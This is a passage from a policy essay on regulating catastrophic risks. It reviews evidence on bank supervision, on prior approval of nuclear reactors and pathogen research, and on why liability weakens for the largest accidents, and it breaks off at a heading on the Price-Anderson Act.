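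The evidence on failures is less direct. Kandrac and Schlusche used the other districts to estimate how much risky property and weak capital raised an S&L's chance of failing, then applied that estimate to the extra risk in the Little Rock district. They calculated that the chance of failure rose by 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26 per cent elsewhere. That amounts to about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

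Failures in the district were also costlier, by at least 30 per cent of the failed institution's assets. Failed S&Ls there were about three times as likely as other failed S&Ls to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed, which suggests that officials had let them stay open too long. The oil price collapse of 1986 probably raised costs too, though commercial bank failures in the same states were not unusually expensive. In the cascade model described earlier, losing staff therefore increased the number of initial failures and let each one grow.

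### Extra attention for the largest bank in a district

Regulators rarely lose almost all their field staff at once. Differences in how much attention they give to similar banks are more common, and *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied these. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, and its examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each district than their size would justify. A bank that ranks near the top in a district of small banks may therefore get more attention than an equally large one in a district with many larger banks.

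The economists matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. Bad loans made up a 15 to 25 per cent smaller share of the top-ranked banks' lending, and their earnings were steadier. A 20 per cent increase in supervisors' hours went with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings, which improved banks' safety as much as adding capital worth 1.5 to 2 per cent of assets. The banks did not grow significantly more slowly or make lower profits.

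This is weaker evidence than the Little Rock experiment, because being the biggest bank in a region could change a bank's behaviour in other ways. For example, its managers may be more cautious because a failure would be a local scandal. Everyone who wrote either study worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in finding that supervision works, and outsiders cannot easily check the confidential data on examiners' hours.

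But other studies have reached similar results by different methods. An earlier version of Kandrac and Schlusche's paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), describes one that used the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices. That study found that banks further from an office borrowed more and were more likely to fail. Another found fewer loan losses at banks that were examined more often.

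### When two examiners disagree about the same bank

Supervisors with the same powers can differ in how willing they are to criticise the same bank. This can be tested in the United States, where state and federal agencies have taken turns examining most state-licensed banks since the mid-1990s, on a fixed rotation of 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule does not depend on a bank's health, neither agency should systematically examine it when it is in worse condition.

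Examiners give each bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), known as CAMELS after its six parts: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. The gap was widest for management, the part that depends most on judgement. The main sample consisted of banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

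After federal examinations, banks reported more capital and lower profits, but also more bad loans. Bad loans rose because examiners made banks admit that borrowers were already in trouble. This is a problem for every study that treats bad loans as a measure of poor supervision, including the cross-country ones, because banks under a lenient supervisor can report few bad loans for years. It also suggests that studies finding fewer bad loans under close supervision, such as the one by Hirtle and colleagues, may understate its benefit.

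States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had more bank failures, and those failures cost more. Leniency may not have caused the failures, since state examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and unemployment itself causes banks to fail. The comparison of state and federal ratings for the same bank is much stronger evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined why state examiners were lenient. The most important reason was concern for the local economy, and agencies with less money and fewer trained staff were also more lenient. They found no support for the usual idea of capture, in which examiners are lenient because they hope for jobs at banks. A state examiner who hesitates to restrict the only bank in a struggling town may be honest and still leave depositors or their insurer with a larger loss.

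Rotation itself weakened supervision. Before it began, federal and state agencies both examined the banks in each period, so a strict examiner was always present. Fraccaroli's finding that shared supervision helps in corrupt countries may therefore depend on two agencies supervising at the same time, because a bank can wait for the lenient one if they take turns.

### Choosing a weak supervisor

Some American financial firms could choose their supervisor by choosing what kind of licence to hold. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) took over supervising savings and loan associations in 1989 and relied on fees from the institutions it supervised. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report on the 2008 crisis by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argued that the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency came to treat banks as customers. If a bank found one agency too strict,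 it could switch to another and take its fees with it.

The insurance company American International Group (AIG) owned a small savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the whole group. Another AIG unit had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities. When the securities lost value in 2008, AIG could not provide the cash its contracts required, and the US government eventually committed about $180 billion to rescue it. The acting head of the OTS later told Congress that the agency had not foreseen how concentrated the risk was.

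The AIG case is clearer evidence of a mismatch between a supervisor's powers and its staff than of a firm shopping for a weak supervisor. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had legal authority over a global financial group, but its experience was mostly with home lenders. People often say AIG shopped for a weak supervisor, and it did open its savings bank voluntarily, but that doesn't prove it opened the bank to get the OTS as its supervisor.

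Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, also failed under OTS supervision in 2008, and it remains the largest American bank failure. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that attributed the failure largely to delayed action, which resulted from inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The bank's sale to JPMorgan Chase spared the deposit insurance fund a loss that would have emptied it.

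Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis, and other agencies took over its banks in 2011. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2018) found that the new supervisors were stricter and that the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent on average. The increase came mainly from banks with plenty of capital, and Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors had made them correct poor management and lending practices. The study provides more evidence about how strictness affects lending than about how it affects disasters, but it weakens one of the main arguments for leniency, which is that strict supervision reduces lending.

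### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a state licence, and the Federal Reserve was its main federal supervisor. As described earlier, the bank lost money on government-backed bonds as interest rates rose, and depositors then rushed to withdraw their money. Examiners had been sending the bank formal warnings for years, which the Federal Reserve calls "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if urgent. The Federal Reserve says it issued 54 of these from 2019 on, and that 31 were still open at the end of 2022.

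Action came slowly even after examiners had identified serious weaknesses:

- In November 2021, examiners considered downgrading the bank's rating for governance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes how staff in Washington let them postpone the annual rating so that they could gather enough support for a downgrade.
- On 31 May 2022, they sent three urgent warnings about the board, risk management and internal audit.
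- In August 2022, they finally downgraded the bank, as the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the agency's own inspector general, reported.
- On 10 March 2023, regulators closed it.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough (Federal Reserve, 2023). Barr also blamed lighter rules and a less assertive approach to supervision, both of which predated his time in the job. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, called the conclusions about supervisors' diminished assertiveness the most interesting in the review, but also the most nebulous.

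Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) gives a different reading, in which the examiners issued plenty of warnings but did not rank them or aim them at the financial risks that destroyed the bank. In this account, they also knew that the bank did not meet standards for liquidity (having enough cash or easily sold assets) but failed to enforce them.

The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different reforms. Examiners need more support from their superiors when they act if they saw the danger and were too timid. If they spent their time on the wrong problems, encouraging them to be tougher would have produced more warnings about minor matters. The 31 open warnings, three times the average for similar banks, support both accounts.

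Amit Seru, one of Agarwal's co-authors, argues that dividing responsibility among overlapping state and federal agencies diluted the response (*Fixing the Fracture*, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research). This can be only a small part of the explanation, because the delay over the rating happened inside the Federal Reserve.

### Examiners stationed inside firms

At the largest American banks, each team of examiners has long worked on a single bank all year, often in the bank's offices. Examiners attend meetings, read internal reports and can notice when a risk manager loses an argument with a trader. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may strengthen the position of a bank's risk managers and can pass on good practice because they see many banks. The NRC similarly stations resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant.

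Examiners who work on site at a bank can still overlook risks in one of its offices. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked at the bank but none were stationed in that office.

Examiners who work closely with a bank learn more about it, but that closeness can also make them reluctant to act on what they learn. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up and supervisors deferred to the banks. One employee told him of seeing regulatory capture within three weeks of starting the job.

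The usual remedy is to move examiners regularly to a different firm. The NRC has traditionally limited a resident inspector to seven years at one site. A newcomer has to rebuild years of informal knowledge, but the Little Rock experiment suggests that this loss is sometimes acceptable. The 250 visiting examiners of 1986 knew nothing about the S&Ls they examined and had no relationships to protect, yet risk-taking stopped growing when they came. Kandrac and Schlusche think the visitors would have achieved even more with local knowledge. The visitors were also looking for crude problems, and a stranger could miss much more at a complicated bank or reactor. The best arrangement is therefore probably a resident team with regular visits from outsiders who can overrule it.

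Hirtle and colleagues measured total hours of attention, so their results do not show whether an hour inside a bank is worth more than an hour at head office.

### From single banks to systemic crises

The best studies concern the risk of individual banks. Whether their results extend to systemic crises depends on why banks fail together.

Suppose a country has 20 banks, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, and a crisis happens if at least five fail that year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crisis is about 1 in 390. If better supervision cuts each bank's chance of failure to 4 per cent, the chance of a crisis falls to about 1 in 1,040. Reducing individual failures by a fifth therefore prevents more than 60 per cent of crises.

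Now suppose crises come from a common cause, such as a property crash that has a 2 per cent chance each year and would ruin most of the banks at once. Supervisors who catch fraud and careless lending at individual banks may prevent many single failures without changing the 2 per cent chance of a crisis. To prevent a crisis, they would have to stop the banks from all making the same bet.

The Little Rock experiment is encouraging on this point because S&Ls across five states moved into property together when their supervisors left, so a property crash would have hurt them all. Hirtle and colleagues also found that extra supervisory attention reduced risk most during downturns, when many banks are in trouble at once.

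Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, and that the gap widened when the local economy was weak. A safeguard that weakens when many banks are in trouble will look much more effective in ordinary years than it is in a crisis. Supervisors can also make banks more alike by recommending the same practices to all of them, which is harmful if those practices turn out to be wrong.

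The cross-country studies look at systemic risk directly and found no benefit from strong supervisory powers or good compliance. They are inconclusive, because they would probably miss a moderate effect and do not measure whether supervisors act. Close supervision probably reduces the risk of systemic crises, mainly when supervisors look for risks that many banks share, but no one has measured by how much.

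### American supervision since 2025

The Federal Reserve has deliberately made its examiners more selective. In November 2025 it published new principles from Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, which tell examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than procedures and paperwork. She said the approach was "not about narrowing our focus" (Federal Reserve, 2025). Banking trade groups praised the change and Barr criticised it (Sweet, 2025). The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have moved in the same direction, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Releases Memo Regarding Approach to Bank Supervision*.

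A longer version, Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, followed in April 2026. It allows examiners to issue a formal warning about a bank's safety only if a weakness has already done significant harm to the bank's finances or has a "significant probability" of doing so. Formal enforcement action requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, where "abnormal" means substantially more than significant. Examiners can still raise lesser problems as non-binding observations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the principles favour the banks on balance.

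The change answers the criticism that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had issued too many warnings about the wrong things. One provision, which might have helped directly in that case, now lets examiners establish significant harm by showing that a bank would fall below the "well capitalised" standard if it valued its assets at market prices. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were nearly as large as its capital, and its reported capital left out most of them.

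Other provisions would probably have lengthened the delay. Examiners spent months gathering support for a downgrade, and the new principles require them to have evidence of both probability and severity before they issue even a warning. The principles also tell examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless supervisors have found those auditors inadequate or the auditors have not checked the fix. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors sent their urgent warning about internal audit little more than nine months before the bank failed.

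The threshold is especially poorly suited to tail risk. Guynn and Williams do not define a significant probability. If a 1 per cent chance does not qualify, examiners cannot formally warn a bank about a weakness that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each year, even if the expected loss is larger than that from a more likely but less severe problem. The test also counts only harm to the bank itself, not harm to other banks or the public. The vice chair can grant exceptions, but examiners would have to request each one.

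The principles also restrict "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners compare the same activity at several large banks. A senior official must now find that the benefits of such a review exceed its costs. These reviews take a lot of staff time, but they are one of the best ways to discover that many banks have taken the same risk.

Federal Reserve examiners must also rely as far as possible on the work of a bank's primary supervisor. The earlier memo allowed them to do their own examination only if relying on others was "impossible", according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*. The 2026 version softens this to "not reasonably possible". Avoiding duplicate examinations saves money, but Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient the last time federal and state agencies stopped examining the same banks simultaneously.

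In October 2025 Bowman announced a plan to reduce the Federal Reserve Board's supervision and regulation staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks and are not included in that total, so the cut is far smaller than the one in Little Rock. If it weakens supervision, the first signs are unlikely to be bank failures or bad loans. In the Little Rock district, reported capital rose while the danger grew, and most of the costs came years later.

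## Approval before dangerous work begins

When a dangerous activity requires advance approval, nobody may begin it until a public body agrees that it is safe enough. The applicant has to supply the evidence, and if that evidence is inconclusive, the work does not start. Supervisors, by contrast, examine businesses that are already running, when closing one is expensive, and an inspector who wants to halt work usually has to show that it is dangerous.

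This difference matters most for rare disasters. A new reactor design has no accident record, so nobody can tell from experience whether its yearly chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. That uncertainty delays the project if regulators must approve it before it begins, but not if they only inspect it.

### Rules, numerical goals and safety cases

Regulators decide what is "safe enough" in three main ways, and most combine them.

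The simplest approach is to write detailed rules. For example, the owner of an American reactor must show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if the largest cooling pipe broke completely. Officials can check whether applicants comply with such a rule and hold them all to the same standard. But the rule covers only dangers that officials thought of when they wrote it, and it may make no sense for a reactor that isn't cooled by water.

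Numerical safety goals set a limit on risk and let the applicant choose how to meet it. Under goals that the NRC adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death or of death from cancer. The added risk is therefore limited to roughly 5 in 10 million a year for accidental death and 2 in a million a year for cancer. These rates are too low to observe, so applicants calculate them with probabilistic safety assessment, which leaves out the risk from any accident the analysts don't include.

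The American goals also concern an average individual, which makes them a poor measure of tail risk. A reactor at the cancer limit would cause 0.002 expected deaths a year if 1,000 people lived nearby and two if a million did, but it would meet the goal in either case. In *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2022), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the goals crude and archaic because they ignore the greater harm that radiation does to disadvantaged groups. Britain's nuclear regulator has a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people. Their total frequency at a site should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

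A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An oil company claiming that its crew could survive a gas fire might argue that the crew can reach a shelter within five minutes, that the shelter's walls will hold for an hour, and that rescue takes forty minutes. The evidence would be timed drills, fire tests and records of past rescues. A regulator can then challenge each step, for instance by pointing out that smoke could block the route to the shelter.

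### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Safety cases became prominent after a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift started the pump without knowing this, and leaking gas exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil for some time, which fed the fire.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in 1990 that the operator had never systematically assessed how a major accident could unfold, and that government inspections had been superficial. He recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case and have it accepted. British nuclear sites and large chemical plants already had to produce something similar. He also recommended taking responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production.

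No platform in British waters has had a disaster on that scale since. This is weak evidence, because even if such disasters happened once every 38 years on average, there would be a 37 per cent chance of none between 1988 and 2026.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel touched a very hot air duct, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and it rated a fire of this kind as improbable.

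Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the Nimrod disaster, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The ministry's team accepted the work anyway, and so did QinetiQ, the company it had hired as an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying mistake was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely for thirty years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

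An applicant who has to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson therefore recommends that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. Regulators could require this, but they would need staff who know the system well enough to tell a serious attempt from a token one.

### Slower licensing and incidents at reactors

The best quantitative evidence on prior approval comes from American reactors. Owners used to need a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. Reviews became much longer in the 1970s, when opponents of nuclear power grew more active and a 1971 court ruling required the Atomic Energy Commission to do its own environmental assessments. Reviews for operating licences averaged 21 months for licences granted before the ruling and 82 months for applications made after it.

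In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) tested whether the reactors with longer reviews were safer once they opened. He counted the event reports that 115 reactors filed each month from 1984, when the NRC standardised the reporting rules, to 2020. These reports cover events such as unplanned shutdowns, faulty safety equipment and breaches of operating limits. He compared reactors in the same year and controlled for age, size, ownership, the builder's experience and state politics.

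Each 1 per cent increase in review time was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reported events. The increase from 21 to 82 months therefore corresponds to about 42 per cent fewer reported events (82/21 ≈ 3.9, and 3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58).

Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the fall. Officials reviewed operating licences while the plant was still under construction, so a long review may partly reflect slow building. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for instance, the owner suspended construction after applying for a licence. But the estimate stayed at 0.4 when he controlled for construction time and cost. Poor construction is also unlikely to explain the result, because badly built plants would probably have had both longer reviews and more incidents, the opposite of what he found.

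The length of a construction permit review was not associated with later incidents. Neither was the number of documents that state governments filed in the proceedings, although reviews tended to be longer when states were involved. Delay alone therefore doesn't seem to make a plant safer. Benson suggests that the operating review mattered because it covered limits and procedures specific to each plant, whereas owners often applied for construction permits before finishing their designs.

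The incidents are a proxy outcome, and Benson acknowledges that they are rarely serious. His method may also miss the changes that mattered most for preventing meltdowns. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began eighteen months of public hearings on emergency cooling, which stops a fault from becoming a meltdown. It then applied stricter standards to all reactors, including those already licensed, so a comparison between reactors cannot show the benefit of those standards.

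Delaying a reactor can also harm health. Suppose that 42 per cent fewer incidents meant a 42 per cent lower chance of a meltdown, starting from 1 in 10,000 a year. Over forty years this would prevent 0.0017 meltdowns, or about 17 deaths if a meltdown killed 10,000 people. A large reactor that replaced coal would prevent about 200 deaths a year, on the estimates given earlier, so losing one month of operation would cancel the benefit. The calculation leaves out evacuation and clean-up, and delay does almost no harm to health if the alternative is wind power. Much of the extra review time also overlapped with construction, so it caused no delay. The calculation still suggests that a regulator should look for ways to make reviews faster without making them less thorough.

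### The 2026 proposal for reactor licensing

The NRC says it has found many such ways. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a 553-page rule that would change almost every stage of licensing, as part of the revision under Executive Order 14300. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures and reports that the chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the commission to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The most important changes for prior approval are these:

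- Companies could build more of a plant before they have a permit, because the legal definition of "construction" would cover only parts that matter significantly for safety.
- After the NRC had approved one plant of a given design and it was operating, companies could start building many safety-related parts of a copy as soon as the NRC accepted their application for review. The reactor vessel, the coolant system and the equipment that controls the reaction and removes heat would still have to wait.
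- Applicants could offer risk calculations in place of many fixed limits, and owners could use them to show that a change to a plant does not need prior approval.
- Renewed operating licences could last 40 years instead of 20.

The NRC (2026) says its reactor licensing package would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" that have not kept up with technology. Nieh argues that applying rules written for older designs to new ones requires many exemptions, which are slow and unpredictable. The NRC estimates that it and the industry would save $1.86 billion in total, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

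Eleven state attorneys general want the NRC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they argue that a public hearing means little once a company has built much of the plant. They also object that applicants would decide which parts count as construction, and that the public had only 45 days to comment, compared with 120 for a major reactor rule in 2024. Some of these states favour nuclear power. Illinois, which gets over half its electricity from reactors, says it supports modernising the rules but wants independent inspection and verification to continue.

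Both sides cite the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC thinks some of the plant's design changes that needed its approval may not have been important to safety. The attorneys general reply that early concrete work did not match the approved design, and that redoing it contributed to years of delay.

The attorneys general are right that early building weakens prior approval. The NRC would make companies build at their own risk, but a regulator under political pressure will find it harder to reject a half-finished plant on which a company has already spent heavily. Letting applicants classify their own equipment is also risky. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and key officials did not know that Boeing had made a flight-control system much more powerful. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. However,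 building a turbine hall early creates no radiation hazard, and the NRC could reduce the danger of misclassification by checking each applicant's list before work begins.

A less conspicuous change may matter more for tail risk. The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would sort possible accidents by how often their initial cause is likely to occur. Those with rarer causes would need less cautious analysis, and applicants could drop some "non-credible" events from their safety assessments.

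A good argument for this is that engineers who spend less time on far-fetched accidents can spend more on likely ones. Before 1979 regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, but a small leak through a stuck valve caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. The NRC would also keep its specific rules on a total loss of power and on a reactor that fails to shut down, and applicants would still have to analyse a large release of radioactive material inside the plant.

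But the chances of rare events add up. If an applicant left out 50 kinds of accident, each with a 1 in a million chance per year, their combined chance would be 1 in 20,000 per year. Estimates for rare events are also the least reliable, as the owner of Fukushima Daiichi found after treating a 15-metre tsunami as too speculative to prepare for. A safer version of the rule would cap the total frequency of everything an applicant leaves out.

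McGuire reports that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, also raised concerns, asking the NRC to avoid contradictions between its many overlapping proposals and to keep enough safeguards to protect health and the environment.

The NRC has already changed the hearings in which members of the public can contest an application. Under a rule it completed in October 2026, most hearings should finish in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will now run alongside the staff's technical review instead of starting after it ends. This saves time without changing the safety standard, but opponents will have to start arguing before they can read the staff's conclusions.

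*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a second large proposal, from September, that would revise the rules for reporting non-emergency events, among many other things. If plants have to report less, incident counts will fall without any gain in safety, and studies like Benson's will become harder to do.

### Pathogen research from Asilomar to the funding ban

Biologists themselves began the system of prior approval in their field. In 1974 a group of American biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment for each experiment matched its estimated risk, and that some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

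The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into its Guidelines in 1976. A committee at each institution reviews experiments, and the riskiest also need NIH's approval. NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. No known epidemic has come from this kind of work, but nobody can tell from this record whether the rules prevented one or the danger was always small.

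The Guidelines mainly covered containment. In 2011, two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Critics argued that some experiments should not happen at all, because even a well-run laboratory could have an accident. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.

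The debate showed why numerical safety goals are of little use here. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, put the risk at less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million, and no accident record could show which was right.

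The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review experiments "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. The panel could review only what the funding agency sent it, and it saw only a few projects in its first five years. NIH did not refer the bat coronavirus research it supported in Wuhan, because it judged that the work did not meet the definition. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the standard as vague.

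A broader policy, published in May 2024, gave universities more responsibility for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

This is the July 2026 policy described earlier, which ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. According to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), it appears to cover every pathogen, whereas earlier policies focused on those that could cause a pandemic. It also bars funding for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. CIDRAP reported that agencies were to put the policy into effect in mid-November.

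Many scientists dislike the policy, including some who wanted stricter rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports their fear that vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will fund. Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that other experts warn the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

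The early results support the critics. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so these projects probably posed little pandemic risk. A vague ban may also weaken safety, because researchers have to flag their own work and now have a strong reason to interpret the definition narrowly.

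NIH is separately replacing the rules that grew out of Asilomar. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biological hazards, including unmodified pathogens, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Who falls outside the rules

American policy on risky pathogen research has nearly always applied only to laboratories that take public money. In 1977 Congress considered bills to extend the NIH Guidelines to private companies but passed none.

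The source of funding can also cause confusion inside a university. In 2022 researchers at Boston University gave an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of infected mice, fewer than the original strain but far more than Omicron. When NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment in advance, the university replied that it had paid for the work itself. The university's safety committee and the city's health department had approved the experiment. Boston is unusual in requiring permits for high-containment laboratories regardless of who funds them.

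The federal programme that registers laboratories holding listed agents applies to everyone, but a newly discovered or newly made virus may not be on the list. Some other countries license the laboratory or the pathogen, which covers more of the work that the US rules miss.

| System | What needs approval | Covers private work? |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | Federal funding for possible "dangerous" gain-of-function work | No |
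| US list of dangerous agents | Holding a listed agent, and some experiments with it | Yes |
| Canada | Work with almost any pathogen that causes human disease | Yes |
| Britain | High-risk work with genetically modified microbes | Yes |

Canada's pathogen licensing law has been fully in force since 2015 and makes it a crime to work without a licence. In Britain, an employer needs the authorities' written consent before starting the riskiest genetic work. But a licence mostly certifies that a laboratory can contain a pathogen, and doesn't establish whether an experiment's benefits justify the danger. A licence doesn't guarantee containment either, as the Pirbright site had a government licence when foot-and-mouth virus leaked from its drains.

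The American gap may involve few laboratories, because governments pay for most academic research on dangerous pathogens, but a single careless laboratory can account for most of the total risk. The same gap exists in synthetic DNA screening, in which suppliers check whether an order could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new federal system as workable but notes that only Congress can extend it to all buyers.

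### Evidence on the worst outcomes

The clearest case of prior approval preventing a disaster comes from medicine. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration repeatedly told the company seeking to sell the drug that its evidence of safety was inadequate. The drug was still unapproved when news of the birth defects arrived, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Seventeen American children are known to have had birth defects from thalidomide, mostly because the company had given doctors samples for trials.

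Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, was first concerned about nerve damage in adults. She did not have to predict the birth defects to prevent them, because the applicant had to prove that the drug was safe. This is the best argument for requiring prior approval of technologies whose worst failures nobody has foreseen.

Thalidomide harmed thousands of people within four years, so the difference between countries that approved it and countries that refused it soon became obvious. Reactors and viruses provide no such comparison. Thalidomide also harmed only people who were exposed to it, so a country could protect itself by refusing the drug, but banning an experiment does not protect a country from a pandemic if another country permits the same experiment.

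Approval can also create false confidence. Fukushima Daiichi was licensed when three of its reactors melted down in 2011. American officials accepted BP's oil-spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there. This shows that they either had not read the plan carefully or did not think it mattered. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf, exploded and killed 11 workers.

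For reactors, the statistical evidence consists mainly of Benson's correlation with minor incidents. No comparable study exists for pathogens, and countries record laboratory accidents so differently that a simple comparison of their licensing systems would be of little use. Researchers could learn more from the reviews themselves. If regulators published the changes they required of applicants, outsiders could judge how often a review added a safeguard against a major accident and how often it added only paperwork.

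## Who pays for a catastrophe: liability, insurance and industry self-policing

The owner of a dangerous plant usually knows more about it than the officials who approve and inspect it. Liability law is meant to put that knowledge to use. Owners who must pay for all the harm from an accident have a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if no regulator has thought of it. This works reasonably well for ordinary accidents but badly for the largest ones, because a firm cannot lose more than its assets.

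### Why liability weakens in the tail

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500,000 a year to society. If the operator would pay at most $16 billion, its own expected loss is $160,000 a year, and the safeguard is worth only $80,000 a year to it. If the safeguard costs $300,000 a year, the operator will refuse it, although society would be $200,000 a year better off with it.

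The same operator would buy the safeguard against a smaller, more frequent accident. If the accident cost $10 billion and had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the expected annual loss would again be $1 million, but the operator would bear all of it and would gain $500,000 a year by halving the chance. Limited liability therefore encourages operators to spend more on preventing moderate accidents than the largest ones, even when the largest do just as much expected harm. The gap between the damage and what the operator can pay is far wider for pathogens. A university with $10 billion could pay for only a thousandth of a pandemic that cost $10 trillion.

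Insurance helps if the insurer covers the whole loss and charges riskier plants more, because owners can then lower their premiums by becoming safer. But insurers also have limited money, and they have to know the risk to price it. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), described the situation for severe reactor accidents as "symmetric ignorance", meaning neither the plant's owner nor the insurer knows the true odds.

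### The Price-Anderson Act

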